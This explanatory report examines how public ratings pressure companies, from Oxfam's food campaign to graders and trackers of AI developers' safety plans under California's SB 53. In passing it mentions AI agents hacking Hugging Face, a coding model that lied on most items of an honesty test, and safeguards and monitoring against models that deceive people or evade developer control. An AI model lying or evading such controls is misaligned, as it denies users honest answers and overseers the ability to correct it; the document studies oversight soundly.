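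Oxfam campaigned alongside the scores. It counted on companies with famous brands to fear angry consumers, and it also recruited investors and negotiated with the companies directly, as Durr (2023) recounts in *Oxfam's Behind the Brands Campaign to Change the Food and Beverage Industry*. Supporters signed petitions, shared material and staged stunts, taking more than 700,000 actions in two and a half years, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *How the Behind the Brands campaign has driven change in corporate policy*.

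Close rivals tended to give in at about the same time. Nestlé, Mars and Mondelez made promises about women in their cocoa supply chains in March and April 2013. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo made promises about land rights between November 2013 and March 2014, and General Mills and Kellogg made promises about climate in July and August 2014.

Oxfam later commissioned four outside evaluations of whether the companies had kept their promises. Fawcett and Zweben (2021), in *Shining a Spotlight*, summarize the results for Oxfam, and they are fairly discouraging:

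- On land, the companies that had made promises wrote land rights into their requirements for suppliers, but few suppliers took them up. The companies often learned of a risky land purchase only once it had become a compliance problem.
- On women, all three cocoa companies published assessments of the problems. Mars still had no action plan, and the plans from Nestlé and Mondelez bore little relationship to what their assessments had found.
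- On climate, nine of the ten companies had set science-based targets for cutting emissions, but about half of those targets still matched 2°C of warming when the goal had moved to 1.5°C. Most companies had promised to end deforestation in their supply chains by 2020, and serious action on that "remains elusive".

A head office can rewrite a policy fairly quickly, but carrying it out means getting suppliers in many countries to change what they do. On a scorecard based on commitments, a company earns most of its credit before those suppliers have changed. Companies had also signed a set of United Nations principles on women's rights, some without understanding how much work they would require.

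This evidence also has weaknesses. Oxfam chose the evaluators, and nobody compared the ten companies with similar ones that Oxfam had left alone. The companies would probably have set some of their climate targets anyway after the 2015 Paris Agreement.

Oxfam also used the method on seven agribusinesses that trade and process crops for the food brands, including Cargill, Bunge and Wilmar. Most shoppers have never heard of these companies. Their scores rose slightly between 2019 and 2020 but stayed low, and rose least on women, land and climate, the themes on which the brands had made their promises. Oxfam concluded that pressure from the agribusinesses' customers had not led them to change enough. Customer pressure did work in at least one case, when three major food companies stopped buying from a Guatemalan palm oil company. According to Oxfam, the suspension pushed the company to make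 significant progress on workers' rights and transparency. Losing three large customers probably influenced the company more than a low score would have.

### Which firms respond to a bad grade?

The Indian result fits a broader pattern. KLD, an American rating agency, graded companies for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, predicted that firms with poor grades would react most, especially if they could improve cheaply or had more to gain. When KLD began rating more companies, those that received a poor environmental grade did cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better grades or none.

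The worst firms may not respond, however. Powers and colleagues cite research on government rating programs in Indonesia, the Philippines, China and Vietnam, in which many plants moved up from "noncompliant" to "compliant", but plants that started as "flagrant violators" tended to stay there. A grade seems to work best on a firm that is somewhat below the standard and can afford to meet it.

Good grades can also do harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which companies that got favorable ratings went on to perform worse. In an industry of thousands of firms, one leader's slackening would change little. But if there are only five firms, and the best-graded one also has one of the most capable models, its complacency could outweigh an improvement among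 the lowest-graded.

Firms can also work on raising their grade instead of fixing the problem. American law schools at first denounced the *U.S. News* rankings, but applicants and employers took them seriously, so the schools worked on whatever raised their rank, even when it was less clear that students benefited. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) describe this history in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, their study of how companies react when a rater grades their competitors.

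### What small numbers change

A rater can examine each firm more closely when there are only a few. CSE could send inspectors to 28 mills and Oxfam could pay for a separate study of three companies' cocoa policies, but nobody could do this for 21,000 facilities. A firm in a group of ten also can't expect to escape attention the way Chevron's Mississippi refinery did when newspapers ignored its emissions.

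Rankings, though, are less informative when only a few firms are rated. One of five firms must come first, however bad it is, and a firm can rise from fourth to third because a rival got worse. A fixed scale avoids both problems. None of the 22 Indian mills in the study earned more than three leaves, so even the best scored below 50 out of 100. With only a ranking, the top mill could have advertised itself as the country's greenest large paper mill.

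Public rating also depends on customers having alternatives. Sharkey and Bromley point out that consumers and investors have more alternatives to a badly graded firm when a rater grades more of its competitors. They found that companies often cut emissions when a rater covered a larger share of their peers, although this depended on the company's own grade and often on competition and regulation. They measured the share of peers rated, not the number, so a group of five firms could face this pressure if someone rated all five. But a customer unhappy with one would have only four others to choose from, and those four might have similar grades.

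Firms in a small group can also easily watch each other. This seems to have helped in the food industry, where a promise from one firm made rivals without one look bad. But if one firm weakens a commitment and suffers no penalty, the others learn that they can do the same, and a rating that compares firms only with each other will not show that they have all got worse. None of the three cases includes a joint retreat, so this danger is an inference. The closest example is the end of British Columbia's "of concern" list, where complaints from several companies helped remove the standard they disliked.

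### One firm's accident is everyone's problem

Firms in the same industry also share a reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King cite research showing that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares fell by more than those of the company making the recall. King, Lenox and Barnett had earlier called this shared reputation a "reputation commons", which every member depends on and any member can damage. It arises when outsiders can't judge one firm separately from its rivals.

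Barnett and King tested the idea on the American chemical industry, using 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and the share prices of 735 firms. The firms responsible for the accidents lost about 1 percent of their expected value within five days. The harm to other chemical firms grew after the Bhopal disaster. A Dow vice president said everybody realized then that another company's accident would hurt them all.

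The industry responded with Responsible Care, a program of voluntary rules that its trade association made a condition of membership from 1990. Members opened their plants to visitors, worked with local officials and paid for advertising. After the program began, an accident at one firm did less damage to the others' share prices. Yet earlier studies found that members had cut their pollution no faster than non-members, and no outside body certified that members were following the rules.

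A shared reputation gives firms a strong reason to act together after a scandal, but their response may be mostly public relations. Better information can reduce alarm about an accident without reducing the risk of another. Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs discipline their members through pressure from nongovernmental organizations or the threat of regulation. They also need a clear and impartial way to check compliance.

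AI developers share a reputation to some extent. If SB 53 had been toughened after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, it would have bound OpenAI's rivals as well. A good rating system could weaken this shared reputation by showing outsiders which developers are more careful, which gives the careful ones a reason to cooperate with raters. A firm that rates badly would prefer the public to keep thinking that all AI companies are much the same.

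### Which conditions do AI developers meet?

Like the food brands and unlike the agribusinesses, AI developers are few and famous, and their rivals watch them closely.

AI developers are less like the paper mills in what a rater can check. CSE and the Canadian ministry could check a mill's performance against measurements, and CSE could also send inspectors. A rater who reads a safety plan is grading the company's description of what it intends to do.

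A developer can add a missing section to its plan or describe its tests more fully at almost no cost, but holding back a finished model while competitors release theirs could cost it a great deal of money. If firms respond mainly where improvement is cheap, as Chatterji and Toffel expected, ratings should improve the documents long before they lead a developer to delay a release. The food companies' record is consistent with this.

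It is also less clear who would punish a developer for a bad grade. Consumers and businesses can switch between a handful of AI models, but leaving a careless developer does not protect them from a catastrophe that its model helps cause. Each customer has to do the work of switching, while any benefit is shared by everyone. Shoppers also gained little personally from better treatment of cocoa farmers, yet Oxfam's supporters took hundreds of thousands of actions in its food campaign. But signing a petition is much easier than moving a company's software to another model.

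Finally, British Columbia listed mills as out of compliance when they broke the legal limits in their permits, so everyone could see what a mill had to do to get off the list. SB 53 holds a developer only to the plan it wrote itself, so a developer that follows a weak plan would never appear on an equivalent list.

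## How do outside groups grade the plans, and do they agree?

SB 53 does not penalize a weak plan, but several outside groups grade the plans and publish the results as percentages or letter grades. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores only the text of the plans. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded nine companies on their behavior as well as their promises. A Stanford-led team scores how much companies disclose.

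Outside groups mostly agree on which companies are best and worst, and that even the best are not good. They disagree about the companies in between, largely because they measure different things.

### Sixty-five criteria for twelve plans

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. Chow (2024) reported in TIME that its founder, Siméon Campos, wanted to develop a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk. *Towards quantitative AI risk management* describes the ratings as running from zero to five, with a company needing more than four to count as strong. The ratings covered everything a company had made public, including system cards and research papers.

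SaferAI's December 2025 study, cited earlier for its criticism of vague wording, is narrower and more systematic. The researchers assessed only the twelve plans that companies had published under the Seoul commitments. They reasoned that a plan is a standing promise, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once and then dropped. Counting other publications would also have favored the companies that publish far more than others.

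The researchers scored each plan against 65 criteria in four dimensions, which count equally:

- Risk identification covers which dangers the company looks for and how it thinks they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that it has reached the limit.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards, security and the evidence that they work.
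- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. Zero means the plan does not mention the subject, 50 means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 means the researchers could not ask for more. One criterion is whether the plan describes, at least in words, the most risk the company would tolerate in each area. Meta got 75 percent because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. Google DeepMind got 10 percent because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Plans score higher for firm wording such as "we will" than for loose wording such as "we may consider".

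One researcher scored the first three dimensions and a colleague scored governance. Two others checked that the scores were consistent between companies and that the reasons made sense, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. SaferAI weighted the criteria by its own view of their importance. It published more than 100,000 words giving its reasons for every score.

| | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
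|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
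| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

No company reached 50 percent in any dimension. The gap between the top two and everyone else is large, but most of the other gaps are only a point or two.

These scores are already dated, especially for Anthropic, the leader. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's plan, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the new version as a substantial rewrite. SaferAI had given the old plan 50 percent, a joint top score, for its policy on halting development, so that score would presumably fall. Other scores might rise, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Anthropic's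 plan with outside reviews of its risk reports. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the December figures are best read as a record of the plans as they stood in 2025.

### What would a plan made of the best parts score?

The peer ceiling in the last row of the table is the score a company would get if it copied the best existing passage on every point. To calculate it, SaferAI took the highest score that any of the twelve plans received on each of the 65 criteria and combined those scores with the usual weights. The result is 54 percent, three times the median.

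A plan that combined the companies' best passages on governance would score 75 percent in that category, compared with 49 percent for Anthropic, the highest-scoring company. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, got 90 percent for having a management committee on AI risk, and no other company got more than 25 percent for this. OpenAI got 90 percent for its Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic got 75 percent for having an executive in charge of its plan. No company has all three, and the combined plan would also include the best passages on audits, whistleblowing and other governance topics.

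The good ideas are scattered across the companies' plans. A plan that combined whole dimensions, with identification and analysis from OpenAI and treatment and governance from Anthropic, would score just 37.5 percent.

The ceiling combines the best score any company received on each criterion. It is a useful reply to any company that calls the criteria impossible, since a competitor has usually already published something better. But it probably overstates what is achievable. If the researchers scored one company too generously on one criterion, that error raises the ceiling, while most of their overly harsh scores drop out. The best score on 16 of the 65 criteria also came from outside the five leading developers. Those companies may never train a model dangerous enough to require the safeguards they promised. SaferAI acknowledges that they may find ambitious promises easier to publish because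 they face less pressure to carry them out.

### Nine companies and seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index about twice a year. It says it wants to make companies' practices comparable and so put reputational pressure on them.

For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai.

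Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Most are professors, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Each reviewer gave companies letter grades in the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers (A is 4.0, F is 0) and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so the published safety plan directly determines only a sixth of it.

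| | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have not published a plan. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai still got a D- for safety frameworks, one step below xAI, which has a plan. The reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams, whereas SaferAI would have had nothing to score.

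Careful comparisons with the previous edition, from December 2025, are reasonable. Cumming (2025) announced for the institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the edition covered eight companies. The grading was about as harsh, and Kulp (2025) noted in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that few letter grades rose above a C. The institute kept 35 of the indicators and most of the panel. It added Mistral, one new reviewer, and two indicators on serious incidents and military use, both under current harms. The safety frameworks grades are therefore easier to compare over time than the overall grades.

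Small changes in a letter grade mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the 2.3 that equals a C+. The institute's report lists the same score as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Journalists reported the C, for instance in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Grading disclosure and conduct

A company can be very open without having much of a safety plan. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main AI model, from its training data and computing power to its effects on the economy. IBM came first with 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, but had no full safety plan at the time.

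The average score was about 41. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the two years are hard to compare. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses rewritten indicators, several of them stricter than before. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so some of the drop may reflect companies putting less effort into reporting. Some of it does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its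 training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone. He listed what he thought companies should do to prevent an AI catastrophe and scored them on whether they were doing it. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Anthropic 27 percent, Google DeepMind 21, OpenAI 17, Meta 5, xAI and Microsoft 3 each, and DeepSeek 1. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site that September, so it is now mainly of historical interest, though it is still useful for working out why raters disagree.

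### Why Meta and Google DeepMind trade places

Five developers appear in all four ratings:

| | SaferAI, plan only | Future of Life Institute, plan | Future of Life Institute, overall | AI Lab Watch | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | 27% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | 17% | Middle group |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | 5% | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | 21% | Middle group |
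| xAI | 16% | D | F | 3% | 14 out of 100 |

All of the raters put xAI last among these five, and SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch all put Anthropic first. The real disagreement is over Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI has Meta ahead by a point, while Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score. (He had Google DeepMind at 20 percent by the time SaferAI compared the two ratings.)

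About 70 percent of the roughly 16-point gap between Google DeepMind and Meta in Stein-Perlman's scores comes from tests and research, which SaferAI deliberately left out. Testing models for dangerous abilities and preparing to check their behavior counted for 27 percent of his total. Google DeepMind scored 29 percent there and Meta 1 percent, which accounts for 7.6 points of the gap. Doing and supporting safety research counted for 14 percent, and Google DeepMind's lead there adds another 3.9 points.

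Meta's plan is better on paper than Google DeepMind's. It describes concrete scenarios, such as a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network without any human help, and traces how each could lead to catastrophe. SaferAI gave it 41 percent for risk modeling, the highest score of the twelve plans. Google DeepMind's plan leaves more to the company's discretion, with phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", and does not name the bodies that make the decisions.

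Meta's one-point lead also depends heavily on how SaferAI weighted the dimensions. If SaferAI had left out governance, the two companies would have tied, with a total of 70 points each across the other three dimensions. If it had made risk treatment worth 40 percent of the total and the other three dimensions 20 percent each, Google DeepMind would have led by 21.8 to 21.0. Either choice would have been defensible, so Meta's higher rank reflects SaferAI's weights as much as the plans themselves.

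The Future of Life Institute's grades are close to a second opinion on the same question. Its four indicators for safety frameworks match SaferAI's four dimensions, and SaferAI supplied evidence, but the institute's own reviewers did the grading. They ranked the five companies in the same order as SaferAI, except that they put Google DeepMind slightly ahead of Meta, while SaferAI had put Meta ahead. Both companies updated their plans between the two assessments, which may explain the difference.

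That is good agreement, but it would be stronger evidence if the two had worked separately. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research in another domain. Because the three ratings share indicators and evidence, they can easily share mistakes.

The raters agree much less about how good the plans are in absolute terms. Anthropic's plan got 34 percent from SaferAI but a B- from the institute's panel, a much higher mark by usual school standards. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in what it called a rapid review of companies' safety policies, once gave Amazon 58 percent, while SaferAI gave it 18 percent. The two used different criteria, so their scores are not directly comparable. Ratings are decent for comparing plans, but they are a poor guide to whether a plan is good enough, which a regulator would have to judge.

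### Are the scores just opinions?

The scores are largely subjective, and the raters admit it. Stein-Perlman called his scores and weights "largely judgment calls". Stein-Perlman (2025) launched the last version of his scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, where he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers". When a reader asked why he had included so many, he answered that they were much better than nothing and that more cautious alternatives would convey less. Another reader asked what a score of 37 percent meant and got no answer in the thread.

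SaferAI defends its scores on the grounds that anyone can read its reasons and disagree. This is useful because a company that objects to a score can point to the sentence it thinks SaferAI misread. But published reasons do not show how often two people working separately would give the same score. SaferAI's reviewers checked scores that a colleague had already assigned, which helps catch errors but tends to pull reviewers toward the first score.

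*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) classified changes between versions of the plans, then tested the consistency of the method by having an AI model repeat the work three times without seeing any earlier answers. Agreement between the runs was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. It was about 0.9 on whether a commitment had become stronger, become weaker or disappeared, and between 0.76 and 0.80 on the hardest judgments. The same model did all three runs and no second human coded the changes independently, so these scores mostly show that the method is consistent. Readers know even less about the reliability of the other ratings.

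The Future of Life Institute has several experts grade each domain but keeps their individual grades confidential. A C+ might mean that every expert gave a C+, or it might be the average of an A- and a D. The institute could probably already publish the range of grades without naming the experts, which would show whether they agreed.

### Do companies get points for good writing?

SaferAI checks whether a plan describes a process but cannot tell whether the process is good. A company can earn points for setting capability thresholds that are far too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit and then hiring a weak auditor. It might also earn points for a plan it ignores. xAI got 75 percent, a joint top score, for its commitment to tell the public about risks, although it had released Grok 4 without a system card after promising to share test results.

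Conversely, a careful company that writes little would score badly. SaferAI answers that companies ought to write down their precautions, and that a low score means the plan, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. That seems a fair but incomplete answer. SaferAI also concedes that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong promises for the sake of their reputation.

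SB 53, by contrast, gives companies a reason to word their plans vaguely, because they can be fined for breaking them. A company's communications staff might want a specific commitment that earns a few more points from a nonprofit, while its lawyers could advise against it. It is not obvious that the company would choose the higher score.

The Future of Life Institute tries to address the problem by grading conduct as well. For instance, its reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute still has to assume that companies' official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside checks on whether companies follow their plans remain generally limited, partly because little information is public and there are no standardized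 external audits.

### Should AI companies meet nuclear standards?

SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its ideal plan would state a risk limit as a probability and an amount of harm, such as less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. None of the twelve companies does this. Some of the institute's reviewers take a similar view. Russell, quoted by Cumming, wants proof that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million, in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors.

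A developer could reasonably object that a precise number for an AI-assisted pandemic might be little more than a guess, because nobody has data comparable to the decades of data engineers have on reactors and aircraft. SaferAI replies that it chose a demanding benchmark to show how far the industry has to go, and that low scores are natural in such a young field.

The peer ceilings help show where this objection is fair and where it is an excuse. In risk analysis, the part of a plan that would state probabilities, even the imaginary best plan scores only 39 percent, so the methods may not exist yet. In governance, the imaginary best plan scores 75 percent, while the typical company scores 20. Companies in many industries have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees, and AI developers could appoint them without a scientific breakthrough.

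### Who is grading whom?

SaferAI helped G42 write its safety plan, and then ranked that plan third out of twelve, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI discloses this help in its study. The high rank could reflect bias, or it could simply reflect G42's help from people who knew the criteria and would naturally write a plan that meets them. None of the other three ratings covers G42, so there is no independent score to compare.

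Removing G42 would leave the order of the other eleven unchanged, but it would lower the peer ceiling. For example, the best score for a management risk committee would drop from 90 to 25 percent. Part of what SaferAI presents as the industry's best practice therefore comes from G42's plan, which SaferAI worked on.

The transparency index had a milder conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that the scores were final before then, that he left the project, and that another author reviewed his contributions. Such conflicts will be hard to avoid because few people know enough about AI safety to grade these companies, and the companies want to hire or consult the same people.

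The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies while campaigning for them to be regulated. It says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and left the scoring to them, but the institute chose the indicators. Companies score higher on one indicator if they answer the institute's survey, and on another if they endorse a statement it promotes, which opposes building superintelligence before it is safe.

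Those two are among ten indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights they would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, but that could still change a grade that is close to the next one. xAI, which did not answer the survey, got an F with 0.65, just below the 0.7 that a D- is worth. If the reviewers weighted the indicators equally, full marks for answering would have added about 0.07 and raised the F to a D-.

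## How do watchdogs catch quiet edits and broken promises?

A grade describes a plan as it stood when the grader read it. If the company later rewords the plan, or releases a model that it should have held back under the plan, the grade stays the same until the next edition. Trackers are meant to fill this gap. They are public records of what companies promised, what they published and how the text changed. Nonprofits run some of them, and others are largely automated.

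Watchdogs can catch quiet edits fairly easily, because a computer can do most of the work. Broken promises are harder to catch, and the difficulty depends a lot on how clearly the company wrote the promise. The best test so far came in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety plan, apparently the first public allegation under SB 53.

### How a tracker spots an edit

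The basic method is to save a dated copy of a page, fetch the page again later and compare the two. A program can start by turning each copy into a hash, a string of letters and digits computed from the whole text. Changing even one character produces a completely different hash, so comparing the hashes shows whether the text has changed, but not what changed. The program then lines up the old and new sentences and marks those the company added, removed or reworded. The saved copy matters as much as the comparison, because without it a company that deletes a promise can dispute what the promise was.

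Open Terms Archive, a public-interest project, has tracked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services since November 2025. It checks them twice a day, so it can usually date an edit to within about twelve hours. But it mostly tracks companies' rules for using their products, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* includes safety frameworks among the documents it tracks on 59 AI platforms, and it labels each change by severity.

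In September 2026, ConductAtlas flagged an edit to the web page where OpenAI introduces its Frontier Governance Framework. ConductAtlas (2026) compared copies from 7 and 9 September and counted eight sentences in each, three of them modified. The newer copy lacked a title header, included the word "Loading…", and listed a new related article about research grants on AI and teenagers. ConductAtlas rated the edit "low severity", which seems right.

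Three weeks earlier, on 19 August, ConductAtlas (2026) had given the same rating to a more important edit. It reported that OpenAI had reorganized its main safety page and no longer included the Preparedness Framework among the featured publications. Newer material had replaced it, including a post from the day before about pacing model development. OpenAI had not broken a promise, since removing a link does not withdraw a plan, but visitors would now have to look elsewhere to find out what the company had promised.

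The program counted three added sentences in the August edit, but all three were old text mixed with a video playback error message that had split the old sentences in new places. The missing link was in a sentence that the program counted only as modified. So somebody still has to read the flagged edits, and many will probably be like the error message.

Somebody also has to check that the program is watching the right document. The eight sentences from September only introduce OpenAI's framework, which opens in a separate window. OpenAI could rewrite the whole framework without changing any of them, so a useful tracker has to save the framework as well as the page that links to it.

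Since January 2026, a quiet edit to a plan can also be illegal in California. SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change, and their reasons for it, within 30 days. If a tracker has dated copies of two different versions and the company has published no explanation, the copies are good evidence of a violation, although the company could argue that the change was not material. The rule does not cover promises made on a company's other web pages.

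### Lists and deadlines

Trackers kept by hand are better for noticing what a company has failed to publish. METR maintains its list of published plans to encourage comparison and critique, and adds that listing a plan does not mean endorsing it. The list includes older versions, which are useful because a watchdog has to judge a model by the plan in force when it was released, and the company may have replaced that plan since.

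The Midas Project, an American watchdog nonprofit, also tracks deadlines. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until 10 February 2025 to publish their plans. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced in its Seoul Commitment Tracker results that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

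Meta was among the ten, although it had published a plan by then. Anyone can check in a minute whether a plan exists, but deciding whether it covers every part of a commitment requires more judgment, and Meta could reasonably have disputed the result. A tracker that checks only whether plans exist and one that assesses their contents can therefore give quite different counts of how many companies kept the same promise.

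The Midas Project also runs Watchtower, an online dashboard that records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them.

### Checking a model against the plan

To find a violation, a watchdog compares a new model's system card with the company's plan. There are four steps:

1. Find the version of the plan that applied on the release date.
2. Find out which capability thresholds the company thinks the model has reached, or may have reached.
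3. Look up the safeguards that the plan requires at those levels.
4. Look for evidence of each safeguard in the system card, and ask the company about any that seem to be missing.

Any of these steps can go wrong, as three of Watchtower's cases show. Gallagher describes the cases on behalf of the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. These are a critic's accounts, but many of the facts in them are dates and test scores that others can check.

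xAI published a draft plan in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. It released Grok 4 that July without a system card, and published a fuller plan only in August, six months late. The new plan contained an unusually clear rule: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent.

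xAI explained that the rule did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model acts as an agent, as coding models often do. Because the rule was a number, though, nobody had to argue about whether the model was over the limit. xAI could only argue that the limit did not cover the model. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent, just inside the limit.

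The dispute at Google was about which model ran Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. Google updated Deep Think on 12 February 2026, and it scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety plan, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had also run further safety evaluations, and that these showed Deep Think was safe to release.

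Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on this newer model, and that people had therefore used an unannounced frontier model for that week. That is plausible, but the test score can't prove it, since the same model often scores higher when it reasons for longer. Google may also have kept its promise to evaluate the update without publishing the results, and outsiders would have had no way to know.

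Even choosing which document to hold Anthropic to is difficult. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the compliance document is much thinner and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. So even if a watchdog caught Anthropic breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would quite possibly not have broken the law.

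### OpenAI's missing safeguard

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity. Under the company's plan, a model gets that rating if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

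The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three cybersecurity tests: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on flaws in real web applications, and complete operations against a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. The tests were too limited to prove that its cybersecurity capability was High, but OpenAI could not rule this out, so as a precaution it treated the model as High. Mowshowitz (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, praised that decision but criticized much else about the release.

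The decision triggered a list of safeguards. At High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for strong security, protection against misuse by human criminals, and contributions to cyberdefense. It also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", which means heavy use of the model inside the company. The misalignment safeguards are for a model that itself deceives people or gets around its developer's control.

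The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place. OpenAI's system for monitoring its own staff's use of Codex reviewed the model's actions only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that this was not good enough for a Safeguards Report on internal use. Under its plan, OpenAI uses a Safeguards Report to explain how its protections deal with a risk.

OpenAI's plan listed a safeguard for models at High, OpenAI was treating the model as High, and its monitoring fell short of the standard. The Midas Project could establish all of this from two public documents written by OpenAI, so it alleged that OpenAI had broken its plan and thereby violated SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation on 10 February, five days after the model's release.

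OpenAI answered that it was "confident in our compliance". It had already given its main defense in a note in the system card. OpenAI said there that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

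| | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When does the plan require misalignment safeguards? | Whenever a model is High in cybersecurity | Only when a model is High in cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy |
| Does GPT-5.3-Codex have long-range autonomy? | OpenAI cannot prove that it doesn't | No, judging by indirect tests and internal experts |
| What should OpenAI do about unclear wording? | Clarify it before releasing the model | Clarify it in a future version of the plan |

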